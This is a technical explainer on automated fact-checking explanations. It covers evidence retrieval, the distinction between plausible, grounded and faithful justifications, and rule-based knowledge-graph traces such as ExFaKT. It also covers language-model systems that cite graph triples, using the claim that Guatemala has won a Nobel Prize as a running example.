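# Explaining automated fact-checking verdicts: evidence chains, knowledge-graph traces and tests of faithfulness

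## What a fact-checking system outputs and what its explanation should show

Automated fact-checking uses software to check claims against evidence. A claim is a statement that evidence can settle, such as "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January", rather than an opinion such as "cubist art is beautiful". The system looks for evidence (sentences, documents or database entries) and returns a verdict, usually *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough information*. Many systems also return a justification, a text that explains the verdict to the reader.

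*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) notes that a professional may need hours or days to check one claim. It argues that automated verdicts should come with justifications because simply calling a claim false often fails to persuade people, and because the models may be too opaque for anyone to follow their decisions. One text will not necessarily serve both purposes, since a paragraph can persuade readers without describing how the model reached its verdict, and an accurate description of the model may not persuade them.

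### From claim to justification

Automated fact-checking usually has four steps. Claim detection picks out statements worth checking, for example from a debate transcript. Evidence retrieval searches Wikipedia, the web or another source for relevant evidence. Verdict prediction compares the claim with that evidence and assigns a label, and justification production explains the label. The last step, which the survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) calls *explanation generation*, is the newest. Much research omits even evidence retrieval. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from such tools, cites a content analysis in which only 31% of papers that aimed to automate fact-checking included it.

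*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple system whose intermediate steps are easy to see. It ranks Wikipedia pages by the distinctive words and word pairs they share with the claim, keeps the closest pages, and ranks their sentences in a similar way. It then passes the best sentences and the claim to an entailment model. One text entails another when the truth of the first makes the second true. For example, "Asturias was a Guatemalan novelist" entails "Asturias was a novelist". An entailment model learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled, and estimates whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the first text is the evidence and the second is the claim, these three answers become the three verdicts. Thorne and colleagues used a looser standard than strict logic, telling their annotators to ask whether the selected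 sentences gave them "strong reason to believe" the claim.

This system chose the right label for 50.91% of the test claims, where guessing would give about 33%. When Thorne and colleagues also required the right evidence for every supported or refuted claim, the figure fell to 31.87%. For nearly one claim in five, then, the system gave the correct verdict but its evidence did not match what the annotators had marked. Some of that evidence may still have been good, because the annotators had found only about 72% of the sentences that more thorough experts later identified.

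Large language models have since taken over much of the work. *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that retrieve documents for such a model and then prompt or further train it to judge the claim. A single model can now produce both the verdict and the justification, in either order. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) distinguishes systems that produce the two independently, systems that produce them jointly, systems that justify a verdict already given, and systems that reason first and draw the verdict from the reasoning. The order matters because a justification can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

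The labels describe how the claim relates to the evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems never assess whether the evidence itself is reliable. *Not enough information* likewise leaves the truth of the claim open. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose this label for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when given a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence and for "cherry-picking", meaning claims that are technically true but mislead by omitting context.

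### The claim "Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize"

Either of two laureates would be enough to support this claim. Miguel Ángel Asturias received the literature prize in 1967. The Nobel site's page, *Nobel Prize in Literature 1967*, names him and gives the reason for the prize but does not mention Guatemala. However, in *Award ceremony speech*, Österling introduces him on behalf of the Swedish Academy as "the Guatemalan writer". Rigoberta Menchú received the Peace Prize in 1992. Her page on the same site, *Rigoberta Menchú Tum*, gives Guatemala as her birthplace and her residence at the time, and also calls her Guatemalan. Her description as Guatemalan matters because, on the cautious approach to Shakira's citizenship, a birthplace alone might not establish nationality.

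A further difficulty is that Nobel Prizes go to people. Alfred Nobel's will, reproduced in the Nobel Foundation's statutes, leaves each prize to "the person" with the greatest achievement in a field and forbids any consideration of nationality. The statutes let each awarding body decide whether an institution or association may receive its prize, and the *Special regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* allow this for peace. The statutes make no provision for a prize to a country, so the claim is wrong if read literally. But people who say that a country has won a Nobel Prize ordinarily mean that one of its nationals has, and the evidence supports the claim in that sense.

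The verdict therefore assumes that a country has won a prize if one of its nationals has, which none of the Nobel pages states. Guo and colleagues hold that a justification must explain any assumptions or commonsense facts behind the verdict, as well as how the system used the evidence. By that standard, a link to Menchú's page is a weak justification, although most readers would fill in the missing steps without noticing.

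A system can also look for the answer in a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which each entry has a subject, a relation and an object. Such an entry is a triple. With relation names invented for the example, two triples matter here:

- (Miguel Ángel Asturias, nationality, Guatemala)
- (Miguel Ángel Asturias, award received, Nobel Prize in Literature)

Because Asturias appears in both, a program can move from Guatemala to Asturias and then to the prize. It still needs a rule that turns this connection into "Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize", so the unstated premise has to be made explicit. Evidence from text also has to be combined, since the 1967 award page and a sentence about Asturias's nationality settle the claim only together. In FEVER, 16.82% of claims needed more than one sentence of evidence, and for 12.15% the evidence came from more than one page.

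A large language model may need none of this material. It can instead use its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training through adjustments to its parameters, the numbers inside the model. If Asturias or Menchú appeared often enough in the training text, the model can answer "supported" without being shown evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025), a paper on fact-checking with small language models, compares several systems on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right verdict for 53.2% of them without evidence. InFact, which uses the same model but draws on a store of web articles, reached 72.4%.

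The 53.2% is a poor measure of how much GPT-4o knew. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that 61% of these claims are labelled *refuted*, so a program that gave that answer every time would have scored higher. The figure does show that a language model will produce verdicts, many of them correct, without reading anything about the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues foresaw part of the problem and ordered their data by date, so that a model whose training text ended before the test claims began could not have read about them. But the latest of those claims dates from December 2021, so models with more recent training text may well have read the published fact-checks.

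### Plausible, grounded and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. It is *grounded* if the evidence it cites supports its statements. It is *faithful* if it shows what the model's verdict depended on. The usual reference for the difference between plausible and faithful is Jacovi and Goldberg's position paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), though they credit the definitions to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter.

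The literature does not use these words consistently. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes a system for writing fact-checking articles, refers to text "faithful to the supporting evidence", which is groundedness in the terms above. In their list of desirable properties, Eldifrawi and colleagues use "faithfulness" for agreement between the justification and the verdict. A paper that reports faithful explanations may therefore have measured any of several properties.

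The invented cases below use the running claim to show that some of these properties can be present without the others. In each case, a model has given the correct verdict, *supported*.

| Justification and citation | What the verdict depended on | Plausible | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rigoberta Menchú of Guatemala won the Nobel Prize in Literature", citing *Rigoberta Menchú Tum* | Parametric knowledge about Asturias | Yes | No, the page records the Peace Prize | No |
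| "The 1967 literature prize went to Miguel Ángel Asturias", citing *Nobel Prize in Literature 1967* | Parametric knowledge about Menchú | Not to a reader who has never heard of Asturias | Yes | No |
| "Most training claims with the words 'has won' were supported", citing nothing | The wording of the claim | No | No | Yes |
| "The Guatemalan writer Miguel Ángel Asturias received the Nobel Prize in Literature", citing Österling | Parametric knowledge; the verdict is the same without the speech | Yes | Yes | No |
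| The same sentence with the same citation | The speech; without it the verdict is *not enough information* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Guo and colleagues describe early systems that used no evidence beyond the claim itself. A faithful explanation of such a system's verdict would have to appeal to something like the words "has won" in the claim. That explanation looks absurd, but it would be useful to a developer because it exposes a bad method.

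The two justifications that cite Österling's speech are identical, so a reader could confirm every word against the speech and still not know which model wrote the text. Anyone with access to a justification and its sources can check whether it is grounded, meaning that the sources support it. Checking whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its verdict, requires a test on the model itself, such as withholding the speech to see whether the verdict changes.

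Jacovi and Goldberg draw a similar conclusion about human judges. They argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings measure plausibility instead. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model worked.

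They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it always leaves something out, and someone determined to find an input on which it fails nearly always can. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Fact-checking supports this view, because a model may rely partly on the speech and partly on what it already knew about Asturias. A justification that cites only the speech would then be partly faithful.

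Guo and colleagues point out that a good justification reflects the model's reasoning even when the verdict is wrong. If a system refuted the Guatemala claim because it took "Guatemala" to mean the state, a faithful explanation would show this literal reading, so a reader could correct it.

### What the main datasets contain

The FEVER dataset contains 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. Its supported and refuted claims come with the sentences that are evidence for the verdict, but the dataset has no written justifications.

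AVeriTeC has 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim has a written justification and evidence in the form of questions with answers from the web. The annotator who wrote the justification saw the questions and answers but not the original fact-checking article, and had to reach the same verdict as the annotator who had collected them. If they disagreed, the claim went through another round of annotation, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded it if the disagreement persisted. The justifications may still go beyond the evidence. For example, if the claim is that 50% of a group was vaccinated by 1 February and the evidence gives 33% for 31 January, the annotator may reason that such a large rise in a day is unlikely. A strict test of groundedness could mark that sensible inference as an error.

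For *WatClaimCheck*, Khan, Wang and Poupart (2022) collected 33,721 claims from eight fact-checking services, along with the services' review articles and the source articles those reviews cite. They reduced the services' many ratings to three labels: "true", "partly true or false" and "false". They avoided evidence from web searches made after a review appeared, because the results often include news stories that repeat its verdict. Zeng and Gao made ExClaim from WatClaimCheck, keeping the reviews' concluding paragraphs as reference justifications. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, ExClaim later became the test set for a 2026 competition task in which systems write whole fact-checking articles.

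People wrote the justifications in AVeriTeC, WatClaimCheck and ExClaim. Evaluators can compare a system's text with them for content and style, and use the accompanying evidence to check whether the text is grounded. The human justifications don't show why a particular model gave its verdict, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against any use of human reference answers to evaluate faithfulness, because such answers reflect what people think a model ought to do.

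## Tracing a claim with logical rules over a knowledge graph and text

A knowledge graph or a collection of documents may contain the facts that settle a claim without stating the claim itself. Few articles, for example, state that Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, is a British citizen. A program that searches only for direct statements will therefore fail to confirm many true claims. *ExFaKT* (Gad-Elrab, Stepanova and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that uses logical rules to replace a claim with related facts that are easier to find, then returns those facts as a *semantic trace* that a person can read and check. The program is intended for curators of knowledge graphs, who must decide whether a doubtful triple is correct and had previously received little more than a numerical score.

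### Horn rules and the definition of a trace

ExFaKT uses Horn rules. A Horn rule has one conclusion, its *head*, and one or more conditions, its *body*. The conclusion follows when all the conditions hold. One of the rules in the paper is:

citizenOf(X, Y) ← mayorOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)

The expression citizenOf(X, Y) is another way of writing the triple (X, citizenOf, Y). The arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital letters are variables. With Sadiq Khan for X, London for Z and the UK for Y, the rule means that Khan is a citizen of the UK if he is mayor of London and London is in the UK. Each of the three expressions is called an *atom*, whether or not its variables are filled in.

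Gad-Elrab and colleagues take the rule to mean that mayors are *normally* citizens of the country their city is in, but the rule has no exceptions when written as logic. Many of the weaknesses of traces come from this difference.

Given a knowledge graph *G*, a collection of texts *T* and a set of rules *Π*, a trace for a claim *q* is a set of facts *E*, taken from *G* or extracted from *T*, such that *q* belongs to the *closure* of *E*, written *Π*<sup>∞</sup>(*E*). The closure contains everything the rules yield when a program applies them to *E*, then to the results, and so on until nothing new appears. A claim that is already in the graph is its own trace, though a trivial one. The definition does not require the rules to be true.

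### How ExFaKT builds a trace

ExFaKT works backwards from the claim, because extracting every fact from Wikipedia and applying every rule to see whether the claim turned up would take far too much computation. It uses two operations. *Bind* searches the graph and the text for an atom and fills in its variables. *Rewrite* finds a rule whose head matches the atom and replaces the atom with the rule's body.

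To search text, ExFaKT turns an atom into words using a dictionary of paraphrases (such as "has nationality" for citizenship) and lists of alternative names. It then searches for matching documents and uses name-recognition software to fill in any missing person, place or thing.

Gad-Elrab and colleagues illustrate the process with the claim that George Lucas influenced the film director Christopher Nolan:

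1. ExFaKT finds the claim in neither the graph nor the text. It rewrites it with a rule under which Y influenced X if X is a director, Y directed some work Z, and Z inspired X.
2. The graph lists Nolan as a director, which settles the first atom.
3. The graph lists two films that Lucas directed, *Star Wars* and *American Graffiti*, so ExFaKT continues with two candidate traces.
4. A sentence in the text mentions that *Star Wars* inspired Nolan. This completes a trace.
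5. Because text is less reliable than the graph, ExFaKT also tries to rewrite this last atom. A second rule holds that a work inspired an artist who liked it. If the program finds that Nolan is an artist and liked *Star Wars*, it has another trace.

An atom in the graph needs no rewriting. If ExFaKT can neither find nor rewrite an atom, it abandons that candidate. Rules can lead to one another endlessly, so the program limits the depth of rewriting. The claim has depth 0, the atoms from the first rewriting have depth 1, and so on up to a maximum, which was 5 in most of the experiments.

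A claim may have many traces, and ExFaKT tries to produce the most useful ones first. It ranks candidates with fewer atoms first, then those that needed fewer rewritings, and it favours atoms that the graph can supply. Each additional fact may be wrong, and each rewriting relies on another rule that may have exceptions. As a hypothetical example, if two rules each hold nine times in ten and their exceptions are unrelated, a trace that needs both holds about eight times in ten. The graph used in the experiments, YAGO3, has about 5.5 million facts and was built to favour accuracy over completeness, whereas a fact from text depends on a search that may have matched the wrong sentence.

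### The Guatemala trace and its confidence score

"Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize" is one of the examples in the ExFaKT paper, where it takes the form countryWon(Guatemala, Nobel). The program found no direct statement of it but returned a trace of two facts:

- isCitizenOf(Miguel Asturias, Guatemala), from a sentence that begins "Asturias is a Nobel Prize-winning Guatemalan poet"
- hasWonPrize(Miguel Asturias, Nobel), from the graph

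The paper does not print the rule that joins them, but it must look much like this:

countryWon(Y, P) ← isCitizenOf(X, Y), hasWonPrize(X, P)

The rule supplies the premise missing from the Nobel pages. A trace as defined contains only facts, so a reader who rejects that premise can see exactly where to object only if the rule is shown as well. Gad-Elrab, Stepanova and colleagues (2019) present *Tracy*, a web interface for ExFaKT that shows the rules next to the facts, with links to the matched sentences.

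The interface also shows a confidence score. Each fact starts with a trust value of 1 if it comes from the graph and 0.5 if it comes from text. The program divides this value by the fact's depth and then averages the results over the trace:

confidence(*E*) = (1/|*E*|) × Σ trust(*a*)/depth(*a*)

Here |*E*| is the number of facts in the trace, and the sum runs over each fact *a*. Both facts in the Guatemala trace have depth 1, so the score is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

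A deeper trace scores lower. Suppose that ExFaKT could not find Asturias's citizenship and had to infer it from a rule given in *Tracy*, under which people are citizens of a country if their birthplace is one of its cities. The trace might then contain these four facts, with sources invented for the example:

| Fact | Source | Depth | Trust divided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| hasWonPrize(Asturias, Nobel) | Graph | 1 | 1 |
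| bornIn(Asturias, Guatemala City) | Text | 2 | 0.25 |
| isA(Guatemala City, City) | Graph | 2 | 0.5 |
| in(Guatemala City, Guatemala) | Graph | 2 | 0.5 |

The average is about 0.56. If the birthplace also came from the graph, the score would be about 0.63, still below 0.75 even though the trace would no longer rely on text.

These scores are not probabilities. The value of 0.5 for text is a setting that users of Tracy can change for each source, and the experiments did not test whether three-quarters of the traces that score 0.75 are right. *Tracy* describes the score as falling when a trace contains more facts, but the score is an average, so it can also rise. Adding a graph fact at depth 1 would raise the Guatemala trace from 0.75 to 0.83. The formula gives no value for a claim that ExFaKT finds directly, because its depth is 0. The most serious problem is that the score ignores the quality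 of the rules, so a trace that uses a poor rule scores as well as one that uses a good rule if the sources and depths are the same.

### How many claims have a trace

The main test used 300 true claims, 50 for each of six relations. Gad-Elrab and colleagues measured recall, here the share of claims for which the program returned at least one trace, regardless of quality. They compared ExFaKT with a direct search for the claim and its paraphrases.

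| Claims | Direct search, Wikipedia | ExFaKT, graph and Wikipedia | Direct search, web | ExFaKT, graph and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six relations | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Who was mayor of a city | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Which country won a prize | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

Rules over the graph alone reached only 0.07, so most of the benefit came from combining the graph with text. ExFaKT did not help with claims about mayors, because articles usually state who the mayor is. It helped most with claims about prizes won by countries, because articles seldom describe a prize as won by a country.

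However, the figure for countries probably overstates how well the method works. YAGO3 has no relation for a country winning a prize, so the researchers compiled these claims mostly with simple logical rules, then deleted half of the graph facts they had used. The claims were therefore of a kind that rules could derive, which may not be true of claims from a newspaper.

### What the crowd study measured

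Gad-Elrab and colleagues next asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the claims from the traces alone. Five workers saw each item. They could answer yes or no, marking either answer "for sure" or "probably", or say that they could not judge. A trace counted as relevant if the majority judged the claim correctly.

All the claims were true, and workers judged them faster and more accurately from traces than from ordinary web search results, taking an average of 27 seconds instead of 51. The majority said yes to the claim for 82% of the traces built from the graph and the web, 64% of those built from the graph and Wikipedia, and 58% of the search results. For 35% of the traces built from the graph and Wikipedia, the majority said no. Each "no" was wrong about the claim, but it may have been a fair response to a weak trace.

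ExFaKT's first trace for a claim was slightly less likely to be relevant than the result of a direct search, by 6% with Wikipedia and 2% with the web. When the researchers counted a success if any of the first five traces was relevant, precision reached 0.87 and 0.97, above the 0.85 for direct search. But this gave ExFaKT up to five chances per claim, while direct search had only one.

Workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.35 for the Wikipedia-based results and 0.03 for the web-based ones. Gad-Elrab and colleagues attribute this to noisy results and the difficulty of the task. Kappa can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, which may account for part of the second figure. The researchers also found that traces were easier to judge when they had fewer facts from text and used fewer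 rules, which matches the program's preferences. However, traces with more facts were easier to understand, so the preference for short traces may not suit readers.

The study's greatest limitation is that it included no false claims. A worker could have finished quickly with a perfect score by answering yes every time. The study therefore cannot show whether a convincing trace for a false claim would mislead people, which is the main danger of giving them explanations. Later user studies did include false claims.

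Another test of ExFaKT used an automatic checker instead of human judges. For each claim, the checker collected up to five traces from supporting rules and up to five from refuting rules, whose heads deny the relation. It scored the claim by subtracting the average confidence of the refuting traces from that of the supporting ones. On a set of claims about politicians, the true claim scored at least as high as its false alternatives in 81% of comparisons, against 79% for TruthFinder, an older method that weighs the votes of different sources. On a second set, the figures were 93% for ExFaKT and 97% for TruthFinder. The traces thus helped to separate true claims from false ones about as well as TruthFinder did, but the test did not measure their effect on readers.

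### Where the rules come from

A trace can be no better than its rules. For the main test, Gad-Elrab and colleagues chose from the best rules that AMIE had found and added others by hand. AMIE is a rule miner, a program that finds rules in a graph. It looks for recurring patterns and builds them up one atom at a time. It discards patterns with too few examples and turns the rest into rules by making one atom the head.

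Gad-Elrab (2021), in *Explainable Methods for Knowledge Graph Refinement and Exploration via Symbolic Reasoning*, defines a rule's confidence, which is separate from the confidence of a trace, as the number of cases in which the body and head both hold divided by the number in which the body holds. In his example graph, six cases fit the body of "people live where their spouse lives", and the head holds in three of them, so the rule's confidence is 3/6. Adding an exception for researchers raises it to 3/4, but Horn rules cannot express exceptions because their bodies contain no "not". The calculation also counts a missing fact as a failure of the rule, even if the graph simply has no record of where someone lives.

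ExFaKT did worse when it relied entirely on mined rules. On 1,763 true claims, recall rose from 0.20 with direct search to 0.35, but precision over the first five traces fell from 0.84 to 0.64. The researchers had already reduced the maximum depth from 5 to 2 to keep errors from building up. Mining can also be slow. According to *HybridFC* (2024), a paper on a fact-checker that combines several methods, one miner needs at least 45 hours for DBpedia, a large graph drawn from Wikipedia.

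People can write rules instead. Gad-Elrab and colleagues gave ten students a 20-minute introduction, then half an hour to write rules for relations of their choice. The students wrote 96 rules, of which the researchers judged 47 strong, 34 valid and 15 invalid. A strong rule captures a cause and applies generally. One example is that people elected in a place are politicians of the country it is in. The "valid" category was loose enough to include the rule that people are citizens of the country they grew up in, which would produce a neat trace for many false claims about immigrants. The students were less successful at writing rules that refute a claim. Of their 27 refuting rules, 10 were strong, compared with 37 of the 69 supporting ones.

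A curator who wants to reject a bad rule must first understand it. *Rule2Text* (2025) notes that mined rules are often hard to follow, especially for non-experts, and uses language models to explain them in plain English. A longer 2025 paper of the same name found that the explanations were most accurate when the model reasoned step by step and knew what type of thing each variable stood for.

### Rules with weights

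In *Explainable Fact Checking with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, Ahmadi, Lee and colleagues (2019) account for the reliability of each rule, which ExFaKT's score does not do. They mine positive rules, which support a claim, and negative rules, which contradict it. Under one negative rule, a person born after a company was founded did not found it. This rule refutes the claim that Elon Musk founded Chevrolet, because the company was founded in 1911 and Musk was born in 1971.

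In answer set programming, a user writes facts, rules and constraints, and a program called a solver looks for a *stable model*, a set of statements that satisfies the rules and contains only what can be derived from them. Ahmadi and colleagues add the constraint that a claim cannot be both true and false. With this constraint, a single bad negative rule can block a true claim if every rule is absolute.

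Their probabilistic version lets a model break a rule with a penalty. Each mined rule has a support *s* between 0 and 1, based on the share of examples that fit it, and its weight is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). A support of 0.5 gives a weight of 0, 0.75 gives about 1.1, and 0.97, the support of the rule about founders, gives about 3.5. The solver adds up the weights of the rules that a stable model satisfies and raises *e* to that sum. Dividing the result by the total for all stable models gives the model's probability. The solver returns the most probable model. The verdict is true if that model contains the claim, false if it contains the claim's negation, and undecided if it contains neither.

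If a rule is missing only one fact, and that fact has no unfilled variables, the system can search the web for it. It adds the fact if a text-mining program gives it a probability above 0.5.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the system on 2,400 claims about four relations, and half of the claims were false. They give full results for places of death. The table shows averages over three sets of 100 true and 100 false claims. Because of rounding, one row adds up to 101.

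| Method | True claims: right, wrong, undecided | False claims: right, wrong, undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Rules without weights | 1, 0, 99 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Weighted rules, graph only | 58, 0, 42 | 62, 11, 28 |
| Weighted rules, graph and web | 62, 21, 17 | 78, 5, 17 |
| KGM, a classifier trained on graph paths | 96, 4, 0 | 7, 93, 0 |

Without weights, the system left almost everything undecided, for two reasons. On average, no rule applied to 42 of the 100 true claims, and weights could not help with those. For most of the others, positive and negative rules contradicted each other, and the weights settled the conflict. Web evidence let the system decide more claims, but it also led to 21 wrong verdicts on true claims, compared with none using the graph alone. A test also needs false claims, because KGM (last row) accepted nearly everything and would have looked like the best method by far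 on true claims alone.

A rule's weight measures how well it fits the examples, so a reader can't tell from the weight alone whether the rule fits them for a good reason. In a worked example, the system correctly concludes that Glen Cook wrote the novel *Cold Copper Tears*. One rule it used, with a support of 0.13, infers a book's author from the author of its sequel. Another, with a support of 0.02, relies on little more than Cook working in the same genre as the preceding book. The rule with the highest support in the list, 0.38, is a negative one that compares a work's running time with the year in which a person became active. This comparison is meaningless, but the rule may work because things with a running time are usually films or recordings, which seldom have an "author" in the graph.

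### Dates and missing facts

Neither system handles time well. Gad-Elrab and colleagues examined ExFaKT's failures in the automatic test and found that relations such as marriage or holding a position needed rules that account for dates. A person may have several spouses in a lifetime, but not all at once. The reconstructed Guatemala rule has the same flaw. It checks that a person is a citizen and has won a prize, but not whether the person was a citizen when the prize was awarded. If a laureate changed nationality ten years later, the rule would credit the prize to the new country too.

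The survey *Knowledge Graph Validation* (2020) describes two programs, DeFacto and TISCO, that try to supply the missing dates by estimating the period in which a triple holds. These estimates help date the facts, but the claim itself may not say what period it refers to. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) found no accepted way to represent the period that a claim in ordinary language covers.

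Guo and colleagues point out that even the largest knowledge graphs are incomplete, so a claim may be true when no path in the graph supports it. *HybridFC* gives the example of a correct statement about an award. COPAAL, a path-based checker, gave the statement a score of 0 because it found no path between the two names. According to Kekatos and colleagues, people routinely read such scores as evidence that a claim is false.

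ExFaKT and the system of Ahmadi and colleagues avoid this mistake by requiring separate rules for refutation. When no rule applies, the proper verdict is *not enough information*. But this makes some false claims almost impossible to refute. To refute the claim that a country has won a Nobel Prize, a system would have to establish that none of the country's citizens is a laureate. A Horn rule cannot express that condition, and an incomplete graph could not confirm it.

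### Why a faithful trace can still be wrong

ExFaKT's automatic checker calculates its score only from the traces. If the sentence about Asturias were removed and the program found no substitute, that trace would be lost and the score would generally change. The traces are therefore faithful, because they show what the result depended on. A single trace may be only part of the explanation, since the score can draw on as many as ten. The weighted system's explanations are faithful for the same reason, since they consist of the rules and facts that the solver used. When a curator reads a trace and makes the decision alone, however, there is no program verdict for the trace to explain, and the curator may have reasons that aren't in the trace.

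Kekatos and colleagues also credit ExFaKT with justifications that, within the range of its rules, follow from the evidence *by construction*, so no one needs to check afterwards that they do. They found no general-purpose method that does the same for other fact-checking systems. But the guarantee applies only to the derivation. If a mayor is a foreign citizen, the rule about mayors will derive a false conclusion from two true facts without any logical error, and the trace will faithfully record that derivation. Unlike with an unexplained score, a curator can see the rule and reject it.

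The guarantee also doesn't cover the steps before the derivation, such as extracting facts from text and translating the claim. ExFaKT extracted Asturias's citizenship from the word "Guatemalan", which can also describe someone's origins. If the speaker meant the Guatemalan state itself, a correct trace still supports the wrong reading of the claim. Kekatos and colleagues call the result of such a mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare verdict would not.

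Many claims cannot be translated well into a single triple. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) applies rules more directly to text. Its method extracts the events in a claim and in the evidence, along with the relations between them, and looks for contradictions between the two causal chains. Other recent systems keep the knowledge graph but give its paths to a language model, which can compare them with a claim in ordinary language without a hand-written or mined rule for every step.

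## Tracing a claim with graph paths that a language model reads

A language model can accept Asturias's prize as support for "Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize" without a rule about countries and their citizens. It reads the relevant triples as text alongside the claim and judges whether they support it. A curator using ExFaKT can read the rule that leads from the facts to the claim, but a language model makes that step internally, where nobody can read it.

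### From the claim to a verdict with cited triples

Many of these systems work in four steps. On the running claim, with relation names and outputs invented for the example, the steps might go as follows:

1. Entity linking matches the names in the claim to entries in the graph. "Guatemala" might be the country, one of its departments or its capital, and "Nobel Prize" might be the prizes in general or one of them. The program picks the country and the prizes in general.
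2. Retrieval looks for paths between the two entries. A path is a chain of triples, and each triple is one *hop*. One path runs from Guatemala to Asturias (nationality), then to the Nobel Prize in Literature (award received), then to the Nobel Prize (part of). Another runs through the United Nations, because Guatemala is a member and the UN won the Peace Prize in 2001.
3. Filtering removes the UN path, which would credit the same prize to almost every country in the world.
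4. The language model receives the claim and the remaining triples. It returns "supported", cites the triples about Asturias and adds a sentence of justification.

For the last step, *KG-GPT* (2023) represents each triple as a list of subject, relation and object, and joins these lists to the claim in the prompt.

Systems differ most in how they retrieve triples. In *ClaimVer*, Dammu, Naidu and colleagues (2024) search outwards from all the linked entries at once until the searches meet. They allow at most three hops between two entries and at most four paths, because looser limits brought in less relevant triples. The Asturias path is just within these limits. In *DARE*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead collect every triple that touches a linked entry and ask a language model to pick the most relevant ones. They acknowledge that this could be slow for entries with thousands of triples,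 and a country's entry is likely to have that many.

### Attributing each claim in a text to Wikidata

ClaimVer checks passages, which may contain several claims, against Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. A language model splits the passage into claims and returns each claim's exact words, a label, the relevant triples and a rationale. The labels *attributable*, *contradictory* and *extrapolatory* correspond to *supported*, *refuted* and *not enough information*. To guard against invented triples, the program also checks that the cited triples were among those it retrieved, but it does not check that the rationale follows from them.

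One of the published examples has this fault. The passage places Airbus in Blagnac, a suburb of Toulouse. The cited triples state that Airbus Operations is in France, that Airbus Corporate Jets has its headquarters in Toulouse, and that Blagnac is in France. According to the rationale, these triples confirm that Blagnac is a suburb of Toulouse, but none of them does, so the rationale is plausible but not grounded in them. The passage contains that statement, and the model may also have known it already.

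The most accurate model that Dammu and colleagues trained correctly labelled 89.23% of the claims it was scored on. Those were only 1,031 of the 1,677 test claims, the ones where the model split the passage exactly as the reference did. Counting all the others as errors would lower accuracy to about 55%, but that would be too harsh because a passage often has more than one sensible split. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, with some manual checking, so the test largely measures agreement with GPT-4. The only score for the rationales was ROUGE, which counts words shared with the reference and would barely penalise the mistake about Blagnac.

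ClaimVer also gives each passage a score between 0 and 1. A claim counts 2 if it is attributable and −1 if it is contradictory. An extrapolatory claim counts 1 if the model found relevant triples and 0 if it found none. The program multiplies this number by a match score, which is half the similarity between the wording of the claim and the triples and half the share of the claim's entities that appear in them. It then combines the results into a single number *x* (the published formula adds them, but the worked examples fit an average) and computes:

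score = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−γ*x*</sup>), where γ is 3 if *x* is negative and 1 otherwise

A single attributable claim with a match score of 0.8 scores 0.83. An extrapolatory claim with the same match score gets 0.69, even though the graph does not settle whether it is true, and a claim with no relevant triples gets 0.5. So related but inconclusive facts can make a passage look better supported than it is.

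### FactKG and arguments for and against a claim

The main test set for this approach is *FactKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023). It has about 108,000 claims to check against DBpedia, each labelled *supported* or *refuted*. As *Fact or Fiction?* (2024) notes, each claim comes with a list of the graph entries it mentions, so FactKG does not test entity linking.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the five kinds of claim in FactKG. BERT, an early language model, was given only the claim. DARE and GEAR, a trained classifier, also used the graph.

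| Kind of claim | Example | BERT | GEAR | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft | 69.64 | 83.23 | 94.44 |
| Conjunction | AIDA Cruise line operated the AIDAstella, which was built by Meyer Werft | 63.31 | 77.68 | 87.58 |
| Existence | Meyer Werft had a parent company | 61.84 | 81.61 | 95.23 |
| Multi-hop | AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg | 70.06 | 68.84 | 77.28 |
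| Negation | AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in Papenburg | 63.62 | 79.41 | 88.89 |
| All | | 65.20 | 77.65 | 88.12 |

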